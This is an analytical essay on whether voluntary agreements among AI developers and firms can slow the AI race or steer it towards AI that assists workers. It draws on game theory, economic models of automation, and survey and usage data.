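# Can voluntary agreements restrain the race to build AI?

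## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the states where they work, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Each has something to lose if a rival gets ahead, so each is under pressure to go faster or take more risk because the others might. This pressure is called race dynamics.

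In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The acceleration comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more research. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the gains in frontier capability without stopping them.

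If nobody can slow down alone, the obvious remedy is to slow down together, but something has to hold that agreement in place. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that once a race has begun, stopping it peacefully takes a national government if the racers are companies, and unprecedented international coordination if they are countries. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but added that he would like the developers to start designing mechanisms for slowing down together voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. The disagreement is about whether voluntary agreements can restrain a race at all.

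### Pace and direction

Competition affects both the pace and the direction of AI development. Pace includes how fast frontier capability grows and how much care developers take along the way. Direction is whether companies build and use AI to replace workers or to help them. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), developers who follow rigorous safety procedures move more slowly and lose ground to those who don't, and a company that keeps its staff while its rivals switch to cheaper AI loses out like a clothing maker that kept using manual looms.

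The pace and direction of AI development may need different remedies, even though they have a common cause. If every frontier developer agreed to halve its spending on training new models, progress would probably slow, but a firm could still use existing models to close its call centre. If the developers instead all agreed to sell AI only as an aid to professionals, capability could keep growing as fast as before. Changing the direction would also require more organisations to cooperate. A handful of developers largely set the pace, while direction also depends on how every hospital, bank and law firm decides to use the AI it buys.

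### Substitutive and complementary AI

Substitutive AI does a task in place of a person. Complementary AI makes a person more capable or their work more valuable. These labels describe uses of AI better than the machines themselves, and medicine is a clear example.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried out AMIE, a medical chat system from Google, at a primary care practice in Boston. A hundred patients with urgent care appointments discussed their symptoms with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The clinician then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses, and saw the patient as planned. Clinicians found that this left them better prepared, which is complementary use. But AMIE also drafted a treatment plan for each patient, which the researchers kept from patients and clinicians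 alike. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Send AMIE's plan to the patient, cancel the appointment, and the same model with the same abilities becomes substitutive. (Whether that would be safe is another matter. A physician watched every chat in the study, ready to step in.)

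Real products can move gradually from one use to the other. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription. In the next stage, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians check a tenth of the prescriptions each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation. The physicians' role can shrink this much without any change to the model.

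Keeping a human involved is not enough to make AI complementary, either. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine two tools for aircraft mechanics. An "automator" guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for certified mechanics. An "assistant" helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. A person does the repair with both tools, but the automator makes the mechanic's training worth less. Even the assistant may hurt experienced mechanics by letting novices compete with them. The economists distinguish five kinds of technology and consider only one, the kind that creates new tasks for people, unambiguously good for workers.

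Their fellow economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects that the same reasoning would count against universal education, which made literacy less scarce and so less lucrative for the few who already had it. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether a given tool will complement experts or substitute for them. Medical evidence supports this doubt, since a tool meant to advise experts can act as a substitute, and one that automates a task can leave them with more to do. *Complements or Substitutes?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI assistance failed to improve radiologists' accuracy on average, and the human's and the algorithm's contributions behaved more like substitutes. Its own findings concern automated insulin delivery, which takes over part of a patient's daily routine, and suggest that this automation may complement clinicians' work.

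*Cognitive Debt* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which an interaction with AI is complementary if it leaves the person better able to do the task unaided. A good tutor would pass, but AMIE's briefing probably would not, since it prepares the clinician for one patient without making anyone better at taking a history. The test is sensible for learning but too strict for judging useful tools, because even a stethoscope would fail it. The broader definition is better suited to work, but it requires somebody to measure the effects after deployment, and members of an agreement that simply banned "substitutive AI" would disagree about what the ban covered.

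### What counts as a voluntary agreement

An agreement is non-coercive if each party is free to refuse it. It is decentralised if the parties make and uphold it themselves, with no authority over them. The two properties often go together, but a contract that companies sign freely and a court enforces is non-coercive without being decentralised.

A non-coercive agreement can still include penalties. Suppose five developers each deposit a billion dollars, and any of them that trains a model above a certain size forfeits the money. The developer that pays may resent the penalty, but it accepted it on joining. A law with the same limit and fine would be coercive for a sixth developer that wanted no part of the deal. Without such a law, though, the sixth developer may become a free rider, a party that stays outside an agreement and gains from the restraint of those inside. A member defects if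 it breaks the agreement or races while the others hold back.

A promise made under threat of regulation is a borderline case. A company might promise safety tests to head off a bill that legislators have ready. The promise is non-coercive by the definition, because the company could have refused with no penalty except a greater chance of a law that bound everyone. But if the company keeps the promise, the bill is partly responsible, so the case is weaker evidence of what companies would do if left to themselves.

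### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reflects the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in the mathematical sense, which means it has a set of players, the choices open to them, and a number, or payoff, for how good each outcome is for each player. In the table below, two developers, A and B, can each restrain themselves or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

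| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't solve this, because the surer A is that B will keep a promise to hold back, the surer A is of getting 5 by breaking its own.

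Both players would choose restraint if the payoffs changed. If both accept in advance a penalty of more than 2 for racing, then racing alone yields less than 3 and racing together yields less than zero, so restraint is the better choice for each player whatever the other does. This is why a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement, which may come from an outside body, a deposit or, if the players meet repeatedly, the threat of future retaliation.

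Now change one number. Let racing alone be worth 2 where it was worth 5.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to restrain if B restrains, but should still race if B races. This is a stag hunt, named for hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Some authors call it a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race, in which neither player can do better by switching alone. Which one the players reach depends on what they believe about each other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. A should therefore restrain if p is above one half, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma A should race whatever the value of p.

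In a stag hunt, therefore, the parties mainly need assurance that the others will cooperate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses two ways to supply it. A commitment device changes the payoffs, as when a public promise puts a reputation at stake, but between states no realistic device could outweigh a fear for survival. Verification lets the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. It doesn't change the payoffs, but it removes the hope of racing undetected. A conditional pledge, which takes effect only if enough others make and keep the same pledge, can also help. In a stag hunt such a pledge is believable, because a developer that sees the others complying has no reason to break it. An agreement is self-enforcing if each member finds it in its own interest to join and keep it without an outside enforcer.

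### Which game is the AI race?

The 5 would most plausibly fall because winning is dangerous. Suppose that winning is worth 5, but the winner has a one-in-five chance of losing control of its AI, in which case everyone gets −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. The same risk lowers the payoff for racing together to −1.2 and for restraining alone to −2, but the payoffs are still ordered as in a stag hunt.

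*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general rule. Let W be the value of winning and D the harm from catastrophe, both measured against an outcome worth zero in which nobody builds. If the rival holds back, racing is worse than holding back too once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the harm equals the benefit. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, even though people often cite that fear. Losing still matters in practice, because the worse it is, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

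The players act on the payoffs they believe they face. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. When the states are close to level and neither sees losing control as harmful enough, racing is the only stable outcome. As the perceived harm rises, the situation can become a stag hunt, and if it is high enough, both sides prefer to pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and likewise finds that shared catastrophic risk could create conditions for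 cooperation. It is therefore a mistake to assume that the AI race is either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A stag hunt requires both sides to take the danger seriously, so one rival that is confident of avoiding it can prevent cooperation.

This way out works much less well for the direction of AI than for its pace. Catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt because it harms the racer along with everyone else. When a company replaces its staff, most of the harm falls on the staff, so the company's payoff stays close to 5. An agreement to favour complementary AI is therefore likely to need more enforcement than an agreement on pace.

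Models like these show what follows from a set of payoffs, but they cannot show which payoffs real developers face. Surveys don't settle this either, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Usage data record what people do with the AI on offer, not what they would have done with something else. Experiments can show how people behave under given payoffs, but the experimenter chooses those payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option do better in any single round than two who both choose the safe one, so they would gain nothing in that round by agreeing to be safe. A dilemma appears only over the whole game, once the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13%. Other industries provide cases with real money at stake, but their technologies were different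 and their harms were often easier to see. The AI companies' own promises are the closest evidence, but the record is short, and it cannot show what the companies would have done without them.

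## Economic models of why competition favours replacing people

Several economic models show how competition can lead firms to automate more than is good for workers, and sometimes more than is good for the firms themselves. Whether a voluntary agreement could help depends on the model. In one, a firm gains by breaking any promise to hold back, while in another, it would keep the promise as long as other firms did.

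### Production as a set of tasks

Much of this work builds on the framework in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). It treats production as a set of tasks, such as taking an order, packing it and answering complaints, each done by either labour or capital (machines and software). Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. New tasks that require people shift work back towards labour, which they call the reinstatement effect. Automation always lowers labour's share of the value an industry adds, but it can raise or lower the number of jobs, because cheaper production may let a firm sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks. New tasks raise both labour's share and the demand for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower US job growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement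 and slower productivity growth.

Automation is called "so-so" if it displaces workers while adding little to output. Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $20 an hour, one for each of 100 tasks, and a machine takes over ten of the tasks, displacing ten people. If the machine costs $19 an hour per task, the firm's hourly costs fall from $2,000 to $1,990, or by 0.5%. If it costs $5, they fall by 7.5%. The firm passes the saving on to its customers, who buy roughly 2% more for each 1% cut in price. With the $5 machine, sales grow by 17% and the firm needs 105 people for the other 90 tasks, more than the 100 it started with. With the $19 machine, sales grow by 1% and it needs 91. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo think "brilliant" automation threatens workers less than the so-so kind.

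The firm will buy the $19 machine anyway, because it saves $10 an hour and others bear the lost wages. If it declines, a competitor can buy the machine and undercut the firm.

### Why the incentives lean towards automation

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that developers, managers and policymakers each have reasons to prefer AI that imitates people over AI that does what people cannot. For a developer, copying a human skill is a safe goal because somebody can already do it. For a manager, labour is the largest item in almost every budget, and testing a machine against the person whose task it takes is easier than redesigning the whole business around a new capability. Policymakers tax work more heavily than capital. If two ventures each make a billion dollars in profit, but one employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody, the second generates far less tax.

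The "trap" is political as well as economic. Workers who aren't needed for production lose their bargaining power, so if the owners of the technology shared its gains at first but later stopped, workers could do little about it. Brynjolfsson also thinks that using the technology to imitate human workers wastes its potential. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had free pots and tunics but nothing like modern medicine.

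Firms seeking profit may neglect complementary AI, even if it creates much more value, partly because they can't collect all of that value. For example, a company that trains its staff to work in new ways may see them take those skills to a competitor. *The Turing Trap* gives reasons to expect a bias towards replacing people, but it is an essay without a formal model and doesn't show how large the bias is. It also deals only with the direction of technology, since Brynjolfsson rejects slowing technology down as a solution.

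Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) conclude in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that US taxes favour replacing workers with machines. Sara Brown's summary of a brief by the same economists, written for MIT's business school, gives an average tax rate of 25% on labour over the last few decades, and 5% on equipment, software and buildings in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings puts the labour rate higher, at above 28.5%. Suppose a worker would do a task for $20 before tax, and a machine would do it for $22. Taxes of 25% and 5% raise these prices to $25 and $23.10, so the firm buys the machine even though it uses more resources than the worker would.

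Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one in their model would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this argument leaves out the other productive work people could do, such as when a self-checkout machine replaces a cashier. The objection is weak unless such work exists at similar pay. In either case, firms could not remove the tax bias by agreement, because only legislators can change tax rates.

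### The AI Layoff Trap

In the so-so example, the firm gains and its workers lose. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms can lose too, because the people they lay off are also customers.

The model has N identical firms in one industry, and each chooses the fraction α of its tasks to automate. Replacing a worker saves the firm s, the wage w minus the cost of the AI. If workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace a share η of the income they lose, each layoff reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The firms split the industry's revenue equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only ℓ/N. Integrating AI also gets harder as a firm moves on to less suitable tasks, and the next task adds an integration cost of kα.

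Each firm therefore automates until kα = s − ℓ/N. To maximise their joint profit, the firms would have to stop earlier, at kα = s − ℓ. The two automation rates differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

One of the paper's illustrations, scaled to a wage of $100 a day, has seven firms and AI that costs $30 per task. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of the income they lose when laid off, and k is $100. A layoff saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the firm bears $5. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, though 35% would be best for all seven. The table gives one firm's daily profit per original job, compared with its profit if no firm automated.

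| | The other six stop at 35% | The other six go to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stops at 35% | $6.10 | −$2.90 |
| The firm goes to 65% | $10.60 | $1.60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gains $4.50 by going to 65% whatever the others do, yet all seven end up with $1.60 when they could have had $6.10. Foreseeing this outcome doesn't help them avoid it. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole $35, whereas with very many firms the rate approaches 70%. Better AI widens the gap in this model. If AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm hopes to take market share by automating faster, but the gains cancel out when all of them do so.

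The March 2026 version of the paper concludes that private bargaining cannot solve this. Workers can bargain with their own employer, but other firms bear most of the lost sales. The firms could bargain with each other, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and none can observe how much its rivals have automated. Automation is also hard to reverse, so retaliation would come too late to undo the damage.

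The conclusion is right about unenforced promises, but it is too broad if it covers every agreement that firms are free to refuse. Suppose six of the seven firms agree to maximise their joint profit. By the paper's formula, they automate 40% of their tasks while the outsider stays at 65%. Each member then makes about $4.80, roughly three times what it makes in the race, and the outsider makes $9.10 by free-riding. The members gain from this partial agreement, but any one of them would make more by leaving (about $6.60, once the remaining five have adjusted). If firms agreed when they joined to be fined for going past 35%, any fine above $4.50 per job would make it pay to comply. They would need to know who had exceeded that limit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a tax authority to work this out from payroll and purchasing records. Firms could let an auditor see the same records, but they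 could not fine a company that never joined.

A tax has no such gap, at least within one country. In the example, a tax of $30 on each automated task charges a firm for the harm it does to the other six, and lowers the automation rate at all seven from 65% to 35%. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would leave the rate at 65%, because neither changes what a firm gains from one more layoff. Sharing profits with workers would bring the rate closer to 35%, but no firm would choose to do this alone.

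These results depend on several assumptions, including that displaced workers lose income overall. If new jobs replaced all the lost income, η would equal 1 and the problem would vanish. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to earlier waves of displacement, which caused large and lasting losses of earnings. They also say that the effect may be too small to detect so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. This is a sign of displacement in one group, but it is weak evidence about total spending.

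The assumption that matters most for agreements is that workers spend their money in the industry that employs them. Half of one's income is a lot to spend on one industry's products. A bank clerk who loses her job cuts back mainly on groceries and rent, so banks would gain almost nothing in sales by agreeing to keep their clerks. The paper calls its single-industry model conservative because in a real economy layoffs in each industry would reduce sales in all the others. That may be true of the total harm, but because the lost sales are spread across industries, an agreement would have to cover much of the economy before its members recovered their own losses.

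The basic model holds output fixed and assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this and find that the gap narrows when owners spend more. Other models let the economy adjust more fully. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work, so automation shifts tasks to machines without reducing employment. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, lets prices, wages and savings all respond. In that model, automation lowers consumption if workers find it harder to move into skilled jobs as a result and few people own the gains, but raises consumption if productivity grows strongly and ownership is broad. A rough comparison with US data puts the present economy near the boundary between these outcomes. The layoff trap is therefore a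 real possibility, but nobody has shown that the economy is in it.

### When firms would keep their staff if others did

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) starts from the same link between wages and sales but arrives at a different game. Its firms are local services, such as law practices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a team of specialists working with it. A team improves the service, so the firm spends less of each dollar of sales on AI, but it has to pay the team's salaries even when business is slow. Automated firms pay for AI only as orders come in, and that money goes to a supplier outside the region.

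This example uses invented figures to illustrate the model. Each firm sells $100 of services if all local firms keep their teams and $90 if they all automate, because laid-off specialists spend less. A firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, then pays its team $19. The table shows a firm's profit at three levels of AI quality, measured by how much of each dollar an automated firm keeps.

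| An automated firm keeps | All keep teams | One automates alone | All automate | One rebuilds its team alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | $61 | $60 | $54 | $53 |
| 65 cents | $61 | $65 | $58.50 | $53 |
| 70 cents | $61 | $70 | $63 | $53 |

At 60 cents the firms are in a stag hunt, where no firm wants to automate if the others keep their teams, or to rebuild its team if the others have automated. An agreement to keep teams would therefore be self-enforcing. At 65 cents the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*, and the agreement would need penalties. At 70 cents the firms all earn more by automating together, so they have no financial reason to agree to keep their teams, even if automation harms their staff.

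An agreement of this kind is therefore easiest to keep while AI working alone is still clearly worse than AI with a team, and it may fail as the technology improves. Waiting is also expensive, because a region that has lost its teams has to pay to recruit and train new ones. Banerjee and Wang find that, where both outcomes are possible, expectations can decide between them. They propose a transfer from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams, which would cost the public nothing and fall to zero once every firm had a team again. China has a similar but compulsory scheme for electric cars, under which carmakers that sold too few paid others 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021. A voluntary version of the transfer would need firms that planned to automate to agree to pay.

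The model also describes a regional economy. Money paid to an AI supplier elsewhere is lost to local shops but not to the world, so the result is less convincing for a country where the suppliers are based.

### Rivalry between states

None of these models includes rival governments, so the claim that international competition adds to the pressure rests here on informal argument. In one version, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose own model has no foreign country, warn that a country could push automation offshore if it were the only one to tax it. They suggest coordination between countries or a border charge like those for carbon.

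Competition for exports also encourages companies to replace workers. A factory that sells mostly abroad loses few customers when it lays off local workers, but it can lose many if a foreign competitor automates first and cuts its prices. Its government may therefore be reluctant to discourage automation, even if it would like to protect jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI tends to save labour and to produce winner-takes-all dynamics that favour rich countries. A government that believes this has a motive to make sure its own companies win.

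This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that states must favour AI that replaces people. A government competing for export markets wants high productivity, and AI that complements workers can provide that too. The government would favour replacing people only where that was the cheaper or quicker way to raise productivity.

### The case that automation helps workers

Joshua Gans's doubts about labelling technologies as good or bad for workers are supported by a model in *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023). The paper argues that automating one person's task can complement another person's work. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and taxi drivers' pay fell. But the maps also let people who could drive but had never learned the streets enter the trade. The United States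 had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number were driving for Uber alone.

In their model, a product requires two tasks. Anyone can do the second, but only skilled workers can do the first well enough to be worth hiring. In an example with three workers, only one is skilled. Before AI, the skilled worker does both tasks and earns up to 1 unit a day, while the other two earn 0.6 each elsewhere. Once AI takes over the first task, all three can work full time on the second. If each produces 1.5 units a day and the AI costs 0.6 units per worker, each can earn 0.9. The skilled worker earns slightly less than before, the other two earn 50% more, and total wages rise from 2.2 to 2.7. If the skilled worker had been the only worker, the same AI would have cut total wages from 1 to 0.9. The effect on wages therefore depends on whose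 skill the AI replaces and how many people were kept out of the work because they lacked that skill.

By the same reasoning, AI that diagnoses patients could make the skills of 760,000 US doctors less valuable while letting three million nurses take on more. Technology that does things no person could do, as Brynjolfsson wants AI to, can instead increase inequality. Agrawal and colleagues note that computers and the internet did so because educated workers were best placed to use them.

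Lower prices strengthen the case, because even workers who gain nothing at work can gain as customers. Lower prices can also expand the market enough to create more jobs than the automation removed, as happened with the $5 machine. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but Brynjolfsson acknowledges that air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots than before. *The AI Layoff Trap* largely leaves out these effects of lower prices. It counts incomes and profits in money, and acknowledges that this understates what people gain when the same money buys more.

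But the optimistic model also makes generous assumptions. In the three-worker example, output rises from 1 unit to 4.5, and every unit sells at the old price. That could happen with cheap rides, because many people wanted rides they could not afford, but it is much less likely with tax returns. In the layoff model, by contrast, output cannot grow at all, and most industries presumably lie between the two. Workers also collect all of the gain in the example, but Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to take it instead.

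The model also depends on people still having a second task to do. When maps took over navigation, people still did the driving, but self-driving taxis now do that too. In another example from Agrawal and colleagues, a call centre, AI suggested answers for agents to pass on to customers, which helped the least skilled agents most. AI that talks to customers directly leaves those agents with nothing to do.

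The critics have the stronger argument about the label. Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice, so he prefers training and tax incentives to rules about particular technologies. For the same reason, it might make more sense for an agreement between firms to set terms for results an auditor can check, such as staff numbers or pay, although these also depend on sales and other things a firm doesn't control.

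The critics have a weaker case on whether firms can be left to choose. Nothing in their model makes a firm consider how its choice affects workers elsewhere, so good results for workers are possible but not assured. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz assess which innovations to encourage for workers' sake by whether the technology complements labour, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much of the product's value goes to labour. Considering workers' pay addresses much of the critics' point, since it distinguishes automating a surgeon's task from automating a cleaner's.

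Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this kind of steering is worth more where the social safety net is weak. They also argue that its value rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable, then falls as the best policy shifts towards redistributing income. An agreement to favour complementary AI would therefore be most useful while people still have skills that the technology lacks. After that, workers would depend on transfers so large that funding them would normally require a government's power to tax.

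## Surveys and usage data on what people want and what gets built

Calls for an agreement on the direction of AI usually rest on the belief that most people would rather have AI that assists them, but competition gives them AI that replaces them. If people don't prefer assistance, an agreement to favour AI that assists them would hold back something they want. Surveys can test what people prefer, and the answer depends heavily on the task. It is much harder to show that competition is the reason people get AI that replaces them.

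### What workers want from AI

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks from a government database of what each occupation involves, and workers answered about tasks they knew from their own jobs. They first considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they wanted an AI system to do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

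For 46.1% of the tasks, the average rating was above 3 ("moderately"), which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. The most common reason for wanting a task automated was to free up time for more valuable work. Strong feelings were rare, with 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6% averaging 2 or less. Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, and favoured automating only 17% of their tasks. A ban on all AI that substitutes for human work would therefore forbid a good deal of automation that workers would welcome.

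People can want to be rid of a task without wanting to lose the wage that comes with it, though. Someone who hopes to spend the freed hour on better work assumes the employer will keep paying for that hour.

The survey also used a five-level scale of human involvement:

| Level | How the work gets done |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to do its best |
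| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and outperform either alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

H3 was the workers' dominant choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts what level was technically feasible. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%.

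These answers may not show that workers want complementary AI, although Shao and colleagues treat them as a measure of what workers desire. Workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and those who chose H3 may have thought only that the AI of early 2025 couldn't manage alone. That opinion should change as AI improves, but a wish to stay involved might not. The question about handing tasks over is the better guide to preferences, and its answers are split almost evenly.

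Anthropic (2026) found the same mixture in a later survey of people who use its AI model, Claude. It linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. When respondents were asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half wanted some form of meaningful work alongside AI. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. The people who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. However, the respondents had already chosen to use AI, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

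### What start-ups and researchers work on

To compare these wishes with what gets built, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks in their survey. In 41% of the matches, the task was one that workers did not particularly want to automate. AI could already do some of these tasks, which the researchers call the "red light" zone, but could not yet do the others.

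The evidence for what the researchers call a critical mismatch is fairly weak. The other 59% of matches were with tasks workers wanted to hand over, and the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between wanted and unwanted tasks. Start-ups seem to have been indifferent to workers' wishes, which is unsurprising if employers buy the products. The matches also show only which task a product concerns, not whether it replaces the worker or helps.

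Research papers on AI agents came closer to what workers wanted. They tended to address tasks that workers would like to hand over but that AI could not yet do well, although most were about computer science and engineering.

### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has tracked delegation and collaboration since early 2025. It sorts conversations into five types, two of which count as automation. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task with little further input, and in "feedback loops", the user gives Claude a task and then sends corrections. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, users work through a task with Claude step by step, ask it to check their work, or learn something from it.

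Use of Claude.ai, the chat service, moved only a little towards automation between January 2025 and February 2026. In January 2025, augmentation accounted for 56% of conversations and automation for 41%. By August, automation was slightly ahead, but Anthropic's January 2026 report showed augmentation leading again in November 2025, with 52% to automation's 45%. Anthropic thinks the August figure overstated the speed of the change but that the underlying trend is still towards automation. In February 2026, augmentation edged up to 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

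Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface, or API, automate much more than people using Claude.ai. In September 2025, Anthropic found automated patterns in 77% of API use, compared with about half of Claude.ai use. Anthropic's March 2026 report describes a sharp fall in the automated share of API use by February. This may not mean that businesses are bringing people back in, because over the same months the API handled a growing volume of work from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which splits each job into many small requests. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. The March report still describes API workflows as far more likely to be directive than chats are.

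The labels "automation" and "augmentation" are a poor guide to what happens to jobs. Asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual counts as automation, though hardly any work is lost. An afternoon of collaboration with Claude counts as augmentation, even if it lets one analyst do work that used to take two.

Usage data suggests that product design affects how much people delegate, though it doesn't show what developers intended. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and a related product called Cowork. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users left more of the decisions to Claude even when both groups were using the same model. If design causes this difference, developers could agree to steer their products towards collaboration without changing the underlying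 models. But people who want to delegate presumably choose the product made for delegating, and the data can't separate that choice from the effect of the design.

### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Surveys of workers leave out people who were never hired, who may be the ones AI is replacing. An August 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited in TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*, found that only 1% of service firms using AI had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. But 12% had hired fewer people, and 11% had hired more. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes few layoffs but reduced hiring.

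*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. This fits the fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Firms that promised each other not to lay anyone off could still replace people by not filling vacancies, so an agreement on staffing would need to count total jobs, and probably junior ones separately.

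### Does the person still add anything?

If an employee adds nothing to what the AI can do alone, a firm has a reason to replace that employee even if it has no competitors. How much competition is to blame for such replacements therefore depends largely on whether people and AI do better together than AI does alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known evidence but now old, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The combination also did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions. One plausible reason for the losses is that people can't always tell when to overrule the AI, so the result gets worse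 when the person is the weaker partner but has the final say.

If that pattern still holds, teams will lose their advantage in more and more tasks as AI improves. The pattern has exceptions, though. Shao and colleagues cite 2024 work on a system called Collaborative Gym, in which people and AI agents together outperformed fully autonomous agents on certain tasks, even ones the agents could complete alone. Those agents were much weaker than today's.

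More recent data suggest that people still make a difference. In February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months were about four percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model and the country. This may be because they were more skilled at using AI, or because users who had poor results had left. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and the data can't settle how much users contribute because nobody measured how Claude would have done without them.

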